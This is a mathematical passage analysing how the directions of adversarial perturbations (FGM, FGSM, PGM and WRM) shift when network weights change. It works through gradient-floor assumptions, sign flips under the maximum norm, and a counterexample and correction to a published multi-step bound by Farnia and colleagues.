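For the proof, suppose that $g$ is the longer one and split the difference in two:

$$\frac{g}{\|g\|}-\frac{g'}{\|g'\|}=\frac{g-g'}{\|g\|}-\frac{\|g\|-\|g'\|}{\|g\|}\cdot\frac{g'}{\|g'\|}.$$

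The first term has norm $\|g-g'\|/\|g\|$. The second has norm $(\|g\|-\|g'\|)/\|g\|$, which is no larger, because the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the distance between the vectors. The norm of the sum is therefore at most $2\|g-g'\|/\|g\|$, which is at most $2\|g-g'\|/\kappa$ because $\|g\|\ge\kappa$.

Lemma 5 combines this with the limit on the gradient shift from the previous section:

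$$\|\delta_{w+u}-\delta_w\|_2\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\|g'-g\|_2\le\frac{2e^2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P_d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[\rho_i+\|x\|_2P_i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\rho_j\Big].$$

The lemma assumes the floor $\kappa$ throughout the ball around $x$, but its proof uses only the gradient at $x$ itself.

### Halving the constant

Massera and Schäffer published the inequality of Lemma 4 in 1958, and it holds for every norm. Zhou, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Some aspects of generalized Dunkl-Williams constant in Banach spaces*, credit Baronti and Papini with proving that the factor cannot be below 2 in any space.

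The factor of 2 is necessary when one gradient is long and the other is short and points the opposite way. For example, if $g=(\kappa,\,0)$ and $g'=(-0.001\kappa,\,0)$, the gradient changes by $1.001\kappa$ and the perturbation reverses, a change of $2\varepsilon$. The bound in Lemma 4 is $2.002\varepsilon$.

If both gradients have length at least $\kappa$, the Euclidean bound is half as large. Let $t$ be the distance between the two gradients after rescaling to length 1. The law of cosines gives

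$$\|g-g'\|_2^2=\big(\|g\|_2-\|g'\|_2\big)^2+\|g\|_2\|g'\|_2\,t^2 .$$

Dropping the first term on the right leaves $\|g-g'\|_2\ge\kappa t$. The perturbation moves by $\varepsilon t$, so

$$\|\delta_{w+u}-\delta_w\|_2\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\|g'-g\|_2 .$$

The Dunkl–Williams inequality of 1964 is slightly stronger:

$$\|\delta_{w+u}-\delta_w\|_2\le\frac{2\varepsilon\,\|g'-g\|_2}{\|g\|_2+\|g'\|_2}.$$

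The inequality follows from the same identity because $t$ is at most 2. Equality holds when the two gradients have the same length or point in opposite directions. The lemma in *On Quasi-inversions* (2012) omits the second case.

There is also a geometric explanation. Both gradients lie on or outside the ball of radius $\kappa$. In the Euclidean norm, scaling each one back to the surface of the ball never increases the distance between them, and multiplying by $\varepsilon/\kappa$ then gives the perturbations. In other norms, the scaling can increase the distance. *Compact retractions and Schauder decompositions in Banach spaces* (2021) bounds the increase by a factor of 2 and notes that, in three or more dimensions, only inner-product norms avoid any increase. The general Dunkl–Williams inequality accordingly has the constant 4 where the inner-product version has 2, so it does not improve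 on Lemma 4 when both gradient norms could be as small as $\kappa$.

The bound with the smaller constant, $1/\kappa$, can fail when only one of the gradients has length at least $\kappa$. *The Dunkl–Williams Inequality in an Inner Product Space* (Mercer, 2007) gives the example of $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,2)$. These vectors are 2.24 apart, and 1.41 apart after both are rescaled to unit length. With $\kappa = 2$, the length of the longer vector, the bound would allow a distance of at most 1.12 after rescaling.

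Lemma 5 assumes the floor $\|g\|_2\ge\kappa$ only for the old network, which weakens the bound only slightly when the shift is small. If the shift $\|g'-g\|_2$ is less than $\kappa$, the angle between the gradients is at most $\arcsin(\|g'-g\|_2/\kappa)$. A shift of $0.1\kappa$ then moves the perturbation by at most $0.1001\varepsilon$, compared with $0.1\varepsilon$ if the floor held for both gradients.

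### A worked example

If the gradient is $g=(3,\,4)$, which has length 5, and the weight change adds $(-0.4,\,0.3)$, the new gradient is $(2.6,\,4.3)$, with length 5.02. The shift is perpendicular to $g$ and has length 0.5. With $\varepsilon=1$, the perturbation moves from $(0.600,\,0.800)$ to $(0.517,\,0.856)$, a distance of 0.0996. With $\kappa=5$, the improved bound on this distance is 0.1, and the bound from Lemma 5 is 0.2.

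A shift of the same length along the gradient, $(0.3,\,0.4)$, would not change the perturbation, because it only lengthens the gradient. Neither bound reflects this. Both are tightest when the shift is small and perpendicular to the gradient.

The angle between the two perturbations is 5.7 degrees for any $\varepsilon$, while the displacement falls to 0.00996 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. For Euclidean FGM, attack power therefore scales the displacement but does not affect the stability of the direction.

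No displacement exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so Lemma 5 is informative only if the limit on the gradient shift is below $\kappa$, and the sharper version only if that limit is below $2\kappa$. For the earlier five-layer network with spectral norms of 1.6, the spectral formula gave a limit of 8.0. Even if $\kappa$ were 10.5, the length of the longest possible gradient, Lemma 5 would allow a displacement of $1.5\varepsilon$, and the sharper version $0.76\varepsilon$. With $\kappa=1$, neither improves on $2\varepsilon$.

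### How realistic is the gradient floor?

The theorem that Farnia and colleagues build on Lemma 5 assumes a single $\kappa$ for every network in the class it covers, every label, and every point within $\varepsilon$ of any possible input. Cross-entropy makes this hard to satisfy. If the network gives the label a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores has length at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, so

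$$\|g\|_2\le\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,P_d .$$

In the network above, the gradient has length at most 0.0015 at $p=0.9999$. A single very confident prediction anywhere in the data therefore forces $\kappa$ below that.

A floor that holds throughout the ball also limits $\kappa$ in terms of the loss itself. Start at $x$ and follow the gradient downhill for a distance $\varepsilon$. The path stays inside the ball, and the loss falls by at least $\kappa$ per unit of distance. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so $\kappa\varepsilon\le\ell(x)$, or

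$$\kappa\le\frac{\ell(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=2.44$ and a probability of 0.99 for the correct label, the loss is 0.010 and $\kappa$ is at most 0.0041. A gradient shift of just 0.01 would then make the Lemma 5 bound about 12, which exceeds the perturbation's maximum possible movement of 4.88. A larger $\varepsilon$ also makes the floor harder to satisfy, since it has to hold over a larger ball. This second problem does not affect single-step attacks, which need a floor only at $x$.

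The direction can remain stable even as $\kappa$ goes to zero and the bound goes to infinity. Suppose, in the earlier two-class formula, that new weights raise $p$ from 0.999 to 0.9999 and leave the gradient of the score difference unchanged. The input gradient becomes ten times shorter but keeps its direction. For two classes, Lemma 4 is therefore better applied to the gradient of the score difference, which need not shrink as confidence grows. With more classes, the input gradient is a weighted sum of such gradients, and changing the coefficients can change its direction.

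The single-step direction is unstable when the score difference itself is nearly flat. In the earlier one-number example, the gradient at the starting point was 0.001, and a weight change of 0.002 reversed the attack direction.

To support their assumption, Farnia and colleagues present a histogram of gradient lengths for AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with capped spectral norms. They describe the lengths as nicely distributed and take this as a sign that the floor exists. The histogram covers only the training images, but the assumption also covers unseen images and all the points around them. A histogram also shows more about typical gradients than about the shortest one, which sets $\kappa$.

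Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) object in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the floor is a strong requirement and hard to verify, and that $\kappa$ could be small. They doubt that any reasonable general bound exists without such an assumption, and their generalisation theorem avoids comparing the two perturbations.

The objection is convincing when a single lower bound $\kappa$ on the length of $g$ must hold for all inputs, but it is weaker for an individual input, where the actual length of $g$ can replace $\kappa$. Computing that length takes one gradient evaluation, and the $\arcsin$ bound then needs no assumption about other inputs.

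### Sign flips under the maximum norm

Unlike Lemma 4, Lemma 5 does not hold for every norm, because only the Euclidean attack is a rescaled gradient. FGSM uses the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. An arbitrarily small shift can therefore change the sign of a gradient entry that is close enough to zero, which moves that entry of the perturbation by $2\varepsilon$, so no Lipschitz bound can hold for FGSM.

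If the gradient $g=(5,\,0.1)$ changes by $(0,\,-0.2)$, which is 4 per cent of its length, the Euclidean attack turns by 2.3 degrees. The sign attack turns by 90 degrees, from $(\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon)$ to $(\varepsilon,\,-\varepsilon)$. This turn has a much smaller effect on the loss. With the new gradient $(5,\,-0.1)$, the old sign perturbation still increases the linearised loss by $4.9\varepsilon$, compared with the best possible increase of $5.1\varepsilon$.

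Entry $i$ can flip only if the gradient changes by at least $|g_i|$ in that entry. If no entry is zero and $m$ of the $d$ signs flip, the perturbation moves a Euclidean distance of $2\varepsilon\sqrt m$, and the cosine between the old and new perturbations is

$$\cos\theta=1-\frac{2m}{d}.$$

Here too, the angle does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

The squares of the flipped entries can add up to no more than $\|g'-g\|_2^2$. This limits the number of flips if the gradient has few small entries, but a lower bound on the gradient's norm does not. Suppose a gradient has one entry of 5 and 783 entries of 0.001. Subtracting 0.002 from each small entry flips all 783. This change is only 1.1 per cent as long as the gradient, yet it brings the cosine between the old and new sign vectors to −0.997, almost a complete reversal. The same change turns the direction of the Euclidean attack by only 0.6 degrees.

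A simple random model gives a more typical figure. Let the gradient's entries be independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the shift have independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation $\tau$. Plot $g_i/\sigma$ against the shift in entry $i$ divided by $\tau$. The resulting cloud of points is equally dense in every direction from the origin. The sign flips when a point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\tau/\sigma)$. The expected share of flips is therefore

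$$\frac{2\arctan(\tau/\sigma)}{2\pi}=\frac{\arctan(\tau/\sigma)}{\pi}.$$

In high dimensions the model gives these values:

| Relative shift $\tau/\sigma$ | Signs flipped | Cosine, sign attack | Angle, sign attack | Cosine, Euclidean attack | Angle, Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.994 | 6.5° | 0.99995 | 0.6° |
| 10% | 3.2% | 0.94 | 20.5° | 0.995 | 5.7° |
| 50% | 14.8% | 0.70 | 45° | 0.89 | 27° |
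| 100% | 25% | 0.50 | 60° | 0.71 | 45° |

The sign attack's disadvantage is greatest for small shifts. Its angle is then proportional to the square root of the shift, so making the shift 100 times smaller makes the angle only 10 times smaller, while the Euclidean angle becomes 100 times smaller.

The share of signs that flip depends on both Gaussian assumptions. If the gradient's entries followed a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero, a 10 per cent shift would flip 5.2 per cent of the signs. The shift may also depend on the gradient. A shift that scales every entry by the same positive factor flips no signs, while a 10 per cent shift concentrated on the smallest entries of a Gaussian gradient could flip more than a quarter of all signs.

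### Small entries during training

Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, proposed that these fragile signs contribute to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of single-step training that random starts are meant to prevent. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start, and found that the mean squared difference between perturbations of the same batch of images in consecutive epochs jumped when the failure occurred. In another run, they set the smallest 35 per cent of gradient entries to zero before taking signs, and the perturbations no longer changed abruptly.

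This is suggestive but does not establish the cause. The weights also changed sharply in the same pass as the failure, so the jump in the perturbations could have resulted from the failure. Any other way of avoiding the failure might also have removed the jump.

Setting small entries to zero also moves the discontinuity to the threshold, where entries that cross jump by $\varepsilon$, between zero and $\pm\varepsilon$. Under the Gaussian model with a 10 per cent shift, about 5.7 per cent of entries would cross, and the cosine would rise only from 0.94 to 0.96. The benefit could be larger in practice. Golgooni and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks tend to have sparse gradients, with many entries close to zero. Setting the threshold above that cluster would leave few entries near the threshold.

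The second method identifies fragile signs directly by computing the gradient at three random starting points and keeping only the entries whose signs agree at all three. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, accuracy under a 50-step attack was 47.9 per cent for this method, 47.6 per cent for the threshold method and 45.1 per cent for FGSM with a random start.

### Norms between the Euclidean and the maximum

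For $\ell_p$ norms with $p$ between 2 and infinity, the attack is continuous but can still be very sensitive to small gradient entries. At $p=3$, for example, the factor $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$ in each entry is a square root, which rises infinitely steeply at zero. The earlier change from $(5,\,0.1)$ to $(5,\,-0.1)$ has these effects:

| Norm limiting $\delta$ | Exponent $1/(p-1)$ | Turn of the attack direction |
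|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 2.3° |
| $\ell_3$ | 1/2 | 16° |
| $\ell_4$ | 1/3 | 30° |
| $\ell_{32}$ | 1/31 | 83° |
| Maximum | 0 | 90° |

This transformation is called the Mazur map, and it takes vectors of length 1 in one norm to vectors of length 1 in another. A map is Hölder continuous with exponent $\theta$ if the distance between two outputs is at most a constant times the $\theta$-th power of the distance between the inputs. Ricard (2014), in *Hölder estimates for the noncommutative Mazur maps*, gives the exponent for the ordinary map and extends the result to operators. For an $\ell_p$ attack with $p\ge2$, the exponent is $\theta=1/(p-1)$. Cheng, He and Xiang (2026), in *Sphere version of Banach–Kadec–Paley theorem*, prove that the exponents for these maps are the best possible.

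An explicit bound follows in a few steps. Divide each gradient by its $\ell_q$ norm, with $q$ defined from $p$ as before. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$ and any $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathrm{sign}(a)|a|^\theta-\mathrm{sign}(b)|b|^\theta\big|\le2^{1-\theta}|a-b|^\theta .$$

Apply this to every entry, raise both sides to the power $p$ and add them up. Since $\theta p=q$, the distance between the perturbations is at most $\varepsilon2^{1-\theta}$ times the $\ell_q$ distance between the rescaled gradients, raised to the power $\theta$. Lemma 4, used with the $\ell_q$ norm, limits that distance. The powers of 2 combine, which leaves

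$$\|\delta_{w+u}-\delta_w\|_p\le2\varepsilon\left(\frac{\|g'-g\|_q}{\kappa_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)},$$

where $\kappa_q$ is a floor under the $\ell_q$ norm of the gradient. At $p=2$ this is the first inequality in Lemma 5. As $p$ grows the exponent approaches zero and the bound approaches $2\varepsilon$, the limit that holds for any two perturbations. For a shift of 10 per cent of the floor, the bound is $0.2\varepsilon$ at $p=2$, $0.63\varepsilon$ at $p=3$ and $1.86\varepsilon$ at $p=32$. Cutting the shift in half lowers the bound by 50 per cent at $p=2$, 29 per cent at $p=3$ and 2 per cent at $p=32$.

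### Norms between $\ell_1$ and the Euclidean

When $1<p<2$, the exponent $1/(p-1)$ exceeds 1, so small entries of the gradient become even smaller in the perturbation and their signs have little effect. An elementary inequality in *Quantitative nonlinear embeddings into Lebesgue sequence spaces* (2012) implies a Lipschitz bound in this range, with a constant that grows roughly in proportion to $1/(p-1)$. That factor is 10 at $p=1.1$ and grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1.

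The direction is now sensitive to small differences between the largest entries. At $p=1$ the whole budget goes to the largest entry. For $g=(5,\,4.9)$ this is the first entry. Lowering it by 0.2 gives $(4.8,\,4.9)$, and the perturbation jumps from $(\varepsilon,\,0)$ to $(0,\,\varepsilon)$, a turn of 90 degrees. The same change turns the Euclidean attack by 1.2 degrees.

Away from such ties, the $\ell_1$ attack is the most stable. Its perturbation stays the same as long as each entry of the gradient changes by less than half the gap between the two largest absolute values. For $g=(3,\,4,\,-12)$ the gap is 8, so changing each entry by less than 4 does not affect the perturbation.

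## How step size and iteration count affect the multi-step direction

If the weights change, the first step of a multi-step attack goes in a slightly different direction, the second starts from a slightly different input, and the gap between the old and new attacks can widen at every step. Farnia and colleagues bounded the final gap in their Lemma 6, but their proof omits part of the gap. The corrected bound grows with the total length of the steps. For attacks that run to convergence, the ratio $s=\varepsilon L/\kappa$ determines whether small weight changes can move the attack a long way. All these results use the Euclidean norm.

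### The published bound

Let $\bar D$ be the limit on the gradient shift $D$ that follows from the spectral norms. For two attacks that each take $r$ steps of length $\alpha$ from the same starting point, Lemma 6 gives

$$\|\delta^r_{w+u}-\delta^r_w\|_2\le\frac{2\alpha\bar D}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1-q^r}{1-q},\qquad q=\frac{2\alpha L}{\kappa}.$$

The last fraction equals $1+q+\dots+q^{r-1}$. If $q$ is below 1, this sum never exceeds $1/(1-q)$, however many steps the attack takes. With $\alpha=0.01$, $L=20$ and $\kappa=4$, $q$ is 0.1, so the limit for a hundred steps is 1.11 times the limit for one.

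If two networks have constant gradients that point in slightly different directions, the attacks on them move apart at a steady rate until they reach the boundary of the ball. A hundred steps can therefore separate the attacks a hundred times as far as one step does.

The proof is by induction. Let $a_k$ be the distance between the two perturbations after $k$ steps. Farnia and colleagues bound the next distance by

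$$a_{k+1}\le\frac{2\alpha}{\kappa}\big(\bar D+La_k\big).$$

The right-hand side bounds only the difference between the two latest steps. But the paper's definition of the attack adds each step to the previous perturbation, $\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon(\delta^k+\alpha\nu^k)$. The induction omits the distance $a_k$ that already separates the two attacks and carries over to the next iterate.

### A linear counterexample

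Suppose a one-layer network has a single output, $w^{\top}x$, and the loss equals that output. The input gradient is $w$ everywhere, so $L=0$. The input is $x=0$, and $\|w\|_2=1$. Adding a weight change $u$ of length 0.1, perpendicular to $w$, changes the gradient to $w+u$. Both gradients have length at least 1, so $\kappa=1$. The attack has $\varepsilon=1$ and takes 100 steps of 0.01, starting from zero.

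On the old network, every step points along $w$, so the attack ends at $w$. On the new network, it ends at $(w+u)/\|w+u\|_2$. The angle between these two perturbations is 5.7 degrees, and the distance is 0.0996. In Lemma 6, $q=0$ and $\bar D=e^2(0.1+0.1)=1.48$, so the upper bound on the distance is $2\times0.01\times1.48$, or about 0.030. The example satisfies every assumption of the lemma, but the distance is more than three times the bound.

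The true distance grows by about 0.001 per step and exceeds the limit at the 30th step. Smaller steps increase the discrepancy. A thousand steps of 0.001 end at the same two perturbations, but the limit falls to 0.003.

The example does not contradict the lemma at the settings Farnia and colleagues used in their experiments. With $r=15$ and $\alpha=2\varepsilon/r$, the limit is 0.39, because the factor $e^2$ leaves much slack. Under the same rule for $\alpha$, the limit is too low at 60 or more steps.

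Theorem 3, the generalisation guarantee for PGM, relies on Lemma 6, so the gap in the proof affects it too. There appears to be no published correction. Xiao and colleagues compare their guarantee with this one but do not mention the missing term. The counterexample and the repair that follows are therefore not from the literature, but both are short enough to check by hand.

At least one later method depends on the faulty condition. In *Adaptive adversarial training method for improving multi-scale GAN*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) restate the geometric bound for image generators that learn from a single picture. Such a generator trains alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their method attacks the discriminator with PGM when $L$ is below $\kappa/(2\alpha)$ and with FGM otherwise. Because $L$ is hard to compute, they use the largest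 singular value of the weight matrix instead.

When they used the trained generators to sharpen low-resolution images, the root-mean-square error was 425 with this switching rule, 1,018 with PGM throughout and 1,431 with FGM throughout. This large improvement does not support the lemma, since switching between attacks could help for other reasons. Their tables of image quality for simple and complex textures are identical in every entry, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

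### Keeping the carried-over difference

Projecting two points onto a ball never moves them further apart. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses this property to show that no PGM step can move the input by more than $\alpha$. Applied to attacks on the old and new networks, it gives

$$a_{k+1}\le a_k+\alpha\,\|\nu'^k-\nu^k\|_2,$$

where $\nu^k$ and $\nu'^k$ are the two unit gradient directions.

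If both networks satisfy the gradient floor, the directions differ by at most $1/\kappa$ times the difference between the gradients. That difference is at most $D+La_k$, so

$$a_{k+1}\le\Big(1+\frac{\alpha L}{\kappa}\Big)a_k+\frac{\alpha D}{\kappa}.$$

Both attacks start from the same point, so $a_0=0$. Solving the recursion gives

$$a_r\le\frac DL\Big[\Big(1+\frac{\alpha L}{\kappa}\Big)^r-1\Big]\le\frac DL\Big(e^{r\alpha L/\kappa}-1\Big).$$

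The general limit of $2\varepsilon$ also applies. When $L=0$, the bound becomes $r\alpha D/\kappa$. In the counterexample, this bound is 0.1, just above the true distance of 0.0996.

Lemma 6 assumes the floor only for the old network. Under that weaker assumption, the directions can differ by twice as much, and $2\alpha$ replaces $\alpha$ throughout. In either case, substituting the spectral limits on $D$ and $L$ gives a usable but much weaker replacement for the lemma.

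A similar recursion appears in work on verifying computer programs. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019) compares two runs of projected gradient descent on different loss functions. Its iterates are network weights, and each step is a multiple of the raw gradient. The analysis includes the difference carried over from earlier steps, which leads to a product of factors $1+\alpha_j\beta$, one for each later step, where $\beta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. This matches an earlier result by Miller and Hardt.

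The exponential growth is real, as a loss with two inputs shows:

$$\ell=\tfrac12L\delta_1^2+\eta\delta_1+\kappa\delta_2.$$

Its gradient is $(L\delta_1+\eta,\ \kappa)$, which has length at least $\kappa$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Let $L=20$, $\kappa=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and suppose the weight change moves $\eta$ from 0.01 to −0.01. The gradient then shifts by $D=0.02$.

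FGM moves by 0.0005. After ten PGM steps of 0.01 from zero, the attacks are 0.00063 apart, which agrees with the first form of the bound to two significant figures. The small sideways component $\delta_1$ increases the sideways gradient, which makes the next sideways movement larger. No better general bound is therefore possible for an attack that has only just reached the boundary.

### Path length matters more than the number of steps

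At a fixed step size, each additional step loosens the bound. With $\alpha=0.01$, $L=20$, $\kappa=4$ and $D=0.4$, the bound is 0.013 after 10 steps, 0.033 after 20 and 0.21 after 50. The last value gives no information because it is above the maximum of $2\varepsilon=0.2$.

The picture changes if the step size shrinks as the number of steps grows. With $\alpha=c\varepsilon/r$, the path length $r\alpha$ is always $c\varepsilon$, and the exponential bound becomes

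$$a_r\le\frac DL\big(e^{cs}-1\big).$$

The number of steps has dropped out. Dividing by the single-step bound $\varepsilon D/\kappa$ gives the growth factor $(e^{cs}-1)/s$. For a path of length $\varepsilon$, just enough to reach the boundary from the centre, it is $(e^s-1)/s$. These are the values for different ratios and paths:

| $s$ | 10 steps, path length $\varepsilon$ | Many small steps, path length $\varepsilon$ | Many small steps, path length $2\varepsilon$ |
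|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 6.39 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 3.19 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 29.5 | 4,405 |

A single step of length $\varepsilon$ is FGM, so its growth factor is 1. For small $s$, dividing the same path into more steps hardly changes the bound, but doubling the path length roughly doubles the bound. At $s=5$ and path length $2\varepsilon$, even a gradient shift of a thousandth of $\kappa$ would make the bound exceed $2\varepsilon$.

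In Lemma 6, by contrast, setting $\alpha=2\varepsilon/r$ turns the condition $q<1$ into $s<r/4$. Any network with finite $L$ and a positive floor would meet this condition if the attacker divided the same path into enough steps, and the limit would shrink towards zero.

The exponential bound also holds when the step size varies, with the sum of the steps $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_r$ in place of $r\alpha$. If the attacker halves the step size after every $m$ steps, the total path length never exceeds $2m\alpha_1$, so the bound stays finite however long the attack runs. If the $k$-th step is $\alpha_1/k$, the total length grows only logarithmically in $r$, so the bound grows as a power of $r$ instead of exponentially. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* uses such a schedule and obtains a bound that grows as a power of the number of iterations. Attacks with momentum need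 a separate analysis because each step also depends on earlier gradients.

Path length also limits how much the loss can rise. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* bounds the gain over $r$ steps by

$$\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\|g^k\|_2+\frac{L\alpha^2r}{2}.$$

The first term is the path length times the average gradient length. The second is $L\alpha/2$ times the path length, so it shrinks when the attacker covers the same path in smaller steps. If the gradients along a path of length 0.1 all have length 4 and $L=20$, the limit is 0.5 for one step and 0.41 for ten equal steps. The smaller limit does not necessarily make the attack weaker, because recomputing the gradient can lead to places where the gradient is longer.

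### When further steps do no harm

Near the boundary, the exponential bound is too pessimistic. It assumes only that projection does not increase distances, but projecting back from outside the ball shrinks them. In the linear example, both attacks stop moving once they reach their final directions, while the bound keeps growing.

To see where PGM stops, suppose that $\delta$ lies on the boundary. Adding $\alpha\nu$ and rescaling to length $\varepsilon$ leaves $\delta$ unchanged only if $\nu$ points straight outwards. The resting points therefore satisfy

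$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_w(x+\delta)}{\|g_w(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

Any maximiser of the loss over the ball satisfies the same equation. It must lie on the boundary, because the gradient is never zero in the interior. The gradient at that point has no component along the boundary, because otherwise moving in that component's direction would raise the loss.

The gradients at two perturbations a distance $a$ apart differ by at most $La$, so the rescaled gradients on the right-hand side differ by at most $\varepsilon La/\kappa=sa$. If both perturbations solve the equation, then $a\le sa$, which forces $a=0$ when $s<1$. The maximiser is therefore unique, and the ball contains no other local maximum where an attack could get stuck.

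The same comparison limits how far the maximiser moves when the weights change. Let $a$ be the distance between the maximisers for the old and new networks. The gradients at these two points differ by at most $D+La$, so

$$a\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}(D+La),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad a\le\frac{\varepsilon D/\kappa}{1-s}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $L=20$, $\kappa=4$ and $D=0.4$, the ratio is $s=0.5$. The single-step bound is 0.01, and the maximiser moves by at most 0.02. If both attacks converge, thousands of extra iterations cannot move them more than 0.02 apart, although the exponential bound reaches its cap after about 50 steps of size 0.01.

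PGM also corrects small errors near the maximiser. Suppose that the perturbation is a small distance $v$ to one side of it. The gradient direction differs from the one at the maximiser by at most about $Lv/\kappa$, so the step increases the sideways error to at most $(1+\alpha L/\kappa)v$. The step also lengthens the perturbation to about $\varepsilon+\alpha$, and the projection then divides both the length and the error by $1+\alpha/\varepsilon$. To first order, one full update multiplies the error by at most

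$$\frac{1+\alpha L/\kappa}{1+\alpha/\varepsilon}.$$

This factor is below 1 exactly when $s<1$, whatever the step size. Larger steps reduce the error faster below the threshold, and they allow it to grow faster above it:

| Step size | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.9$ | $s=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\varepsilon/15$ | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| $\varepsilon/4$ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| $2\varepsilon$ | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
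| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

With $s=0.5$ and the 15 steps used by Farnia and colleagues, an attack that starts from zero reaches the boundary after about half its steps. The other half reduce the remaining error by only about a third, so the attack may stop well short of the maximiser.

These factors apply close to the maximiser. An attack that starts from zero always reaches the maximiser when $s$ is at most $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71), because every gradient in the ball then lies within 45 degrees of the gradient at the centre. The perturbation is a positive combination of these gradients, so it is never more than 90 degrees from the maximiser, and each update along the boundary brings it closer.

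Unlike in FGM, attack power affects the direction here. The limit on the movement, divided by $\varepsilon$, is $D/\kappa$ for a single step and $(D/\kappa)/(1-s)$ at the maximiser. With $L=20$ and $\kappa=4$, the second limit is twice the first at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 4 times at $\varepsilon=0.15$ and 20 times at $\varepsilon=0.19$. The increase could be steeper in practice, because a larger ball can also contain points with shorter gradients, which lowers $\kappa$.

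### Very large steps

As the step size grows, the previous perturbation contributes less and less to the projected result. In the limit it disappears, and the update becomes

$$\delta^{k+1}=\varepsilon\,\frac{g^k}{\|g^k\|_2}.$$

Each iteration is now an FGM perturbation with the gradient taken at the previous perturbed input. No earlier difference carries over, so the recursion is $a_{k+1}\le(\varepsilon/\kappa)(D+La_k)$, with the solution

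$$a_r\le\frac{\varepsilon D}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1-s^r}{1-s}.$$

This is the geometric form of Lemma 6 with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\alpha$, without the factors of 2 because both networks satisfy the floor. The published induction is therefore valid for an attack that discards its previous perturbation at every step. One iteration gives the FGM bound. If $s<1$, the sum approaches the bound for the maximiser as $r$ grows.

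*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* proves the limit for general $\ell_p$ norms in its Projection Lemma and applies it to an attack meant to change the network's scores as much as possible. Within a linear region of a ReLU network, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. Under Euclidean norms, the attack with unlimited step size becomes the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the direction that $J$ stretches most. Each iteration multiplies the current vector by $J$, then by $J^{\top}$, and rescales the result.

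The final direction is less sensitive to small changes in the weights when the gap between the two largest singular values of $J$ is larger. If the values are 3 and 2, each round multiplies the unwanted second component, relative to the first, by $(2/3)^2$, or about 0.44, and the final direction is fairly insensitive to such changes. If they are 3.00 and 2.99, convergence is very slow, and a weight change that swaps their order turns the best direction by 90 degrees.

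The gradient floor does not help in this case. With no perturbation, the scores do not change, so the centre of the ball is a minimum of this loss. The perturbations $\delta$ and $-\delta$ change the scores by the same amount, and the starting point alone determines which of the two the attack finds.

### Penalising length instead of limiting it

Farnia and colleagues also analysed an attack called Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM). It has no fixed budget, and instead subtracts a penalty for long perturbations:

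$$\max_\delta\ \ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)-\frac\lambda2\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

If $\lambda>L$, the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards. The whole objective is then concave and has a single peak, where

$$\delta=\frac{g_w(x+\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

Let $a$ be the distance between the peaks for the old and new weights. The gradients at the peaks differ by at most $D+La$, so $\lambda a\le D+La$, and

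$$a\le\frac{D}{\lambda-L}.$$

This is their Lemma 8, with $D$ covering all perturbations WRM can produce. The proof compares the final perturbations directly, so it needs no induction over steps and has no missing term. It also needs no lower bound on the gradient norm, because it never rescales a gradient to a fixed length.

The bound for the norm ball has the same form, since

$$\frac{\varepsilon D/\kappa}{1-s}=\frac{D}{\kappa/\varepsilon-L}.$$

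A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ with gradient floor $\kappa$ therefore behaves like a penalty of $\lambda=\kappa/\varepsilon$, and the condition $s<1$ corresponds to $L<\lambda$. In the running example, $\kappa/\varepsilon=40$ and $L=20$, so both formulas give 0.02.

The two attacks differ most where the gradient is small. In the earlier one-number example, with loss $\delta^2+w\delta$, changing $w$ from 0.001 to −0.001 moved the best perturbation in the ball by 0.2. Under WRM with $\lambda=4$, the best perturbation is $w/2$, so it moves by 0.001, exactly the limit $D/(\lambda-L)$. WRM keeps the movement small by making the perturbation small. This is enough for a proof about distances, but it doesn't limit the change in angle, and the direction still reverses in this example.

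The condition on $\lambda$ is also hard to meet. For CIFAR-10, Farnia and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to about 0.1, which is 0.002 times the average input length. A five-layer network whose layers have equal spectral norms would need each norm to be below about 0.59 for the spectral formula to guarantee $L<0.1$. The spectral-norm cap that worked best for their AlexNet under PGM was 1.6. The true $L$ can be smaller than the formula's value, but their experiments do not show that it met the condition.

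### Above the threshold

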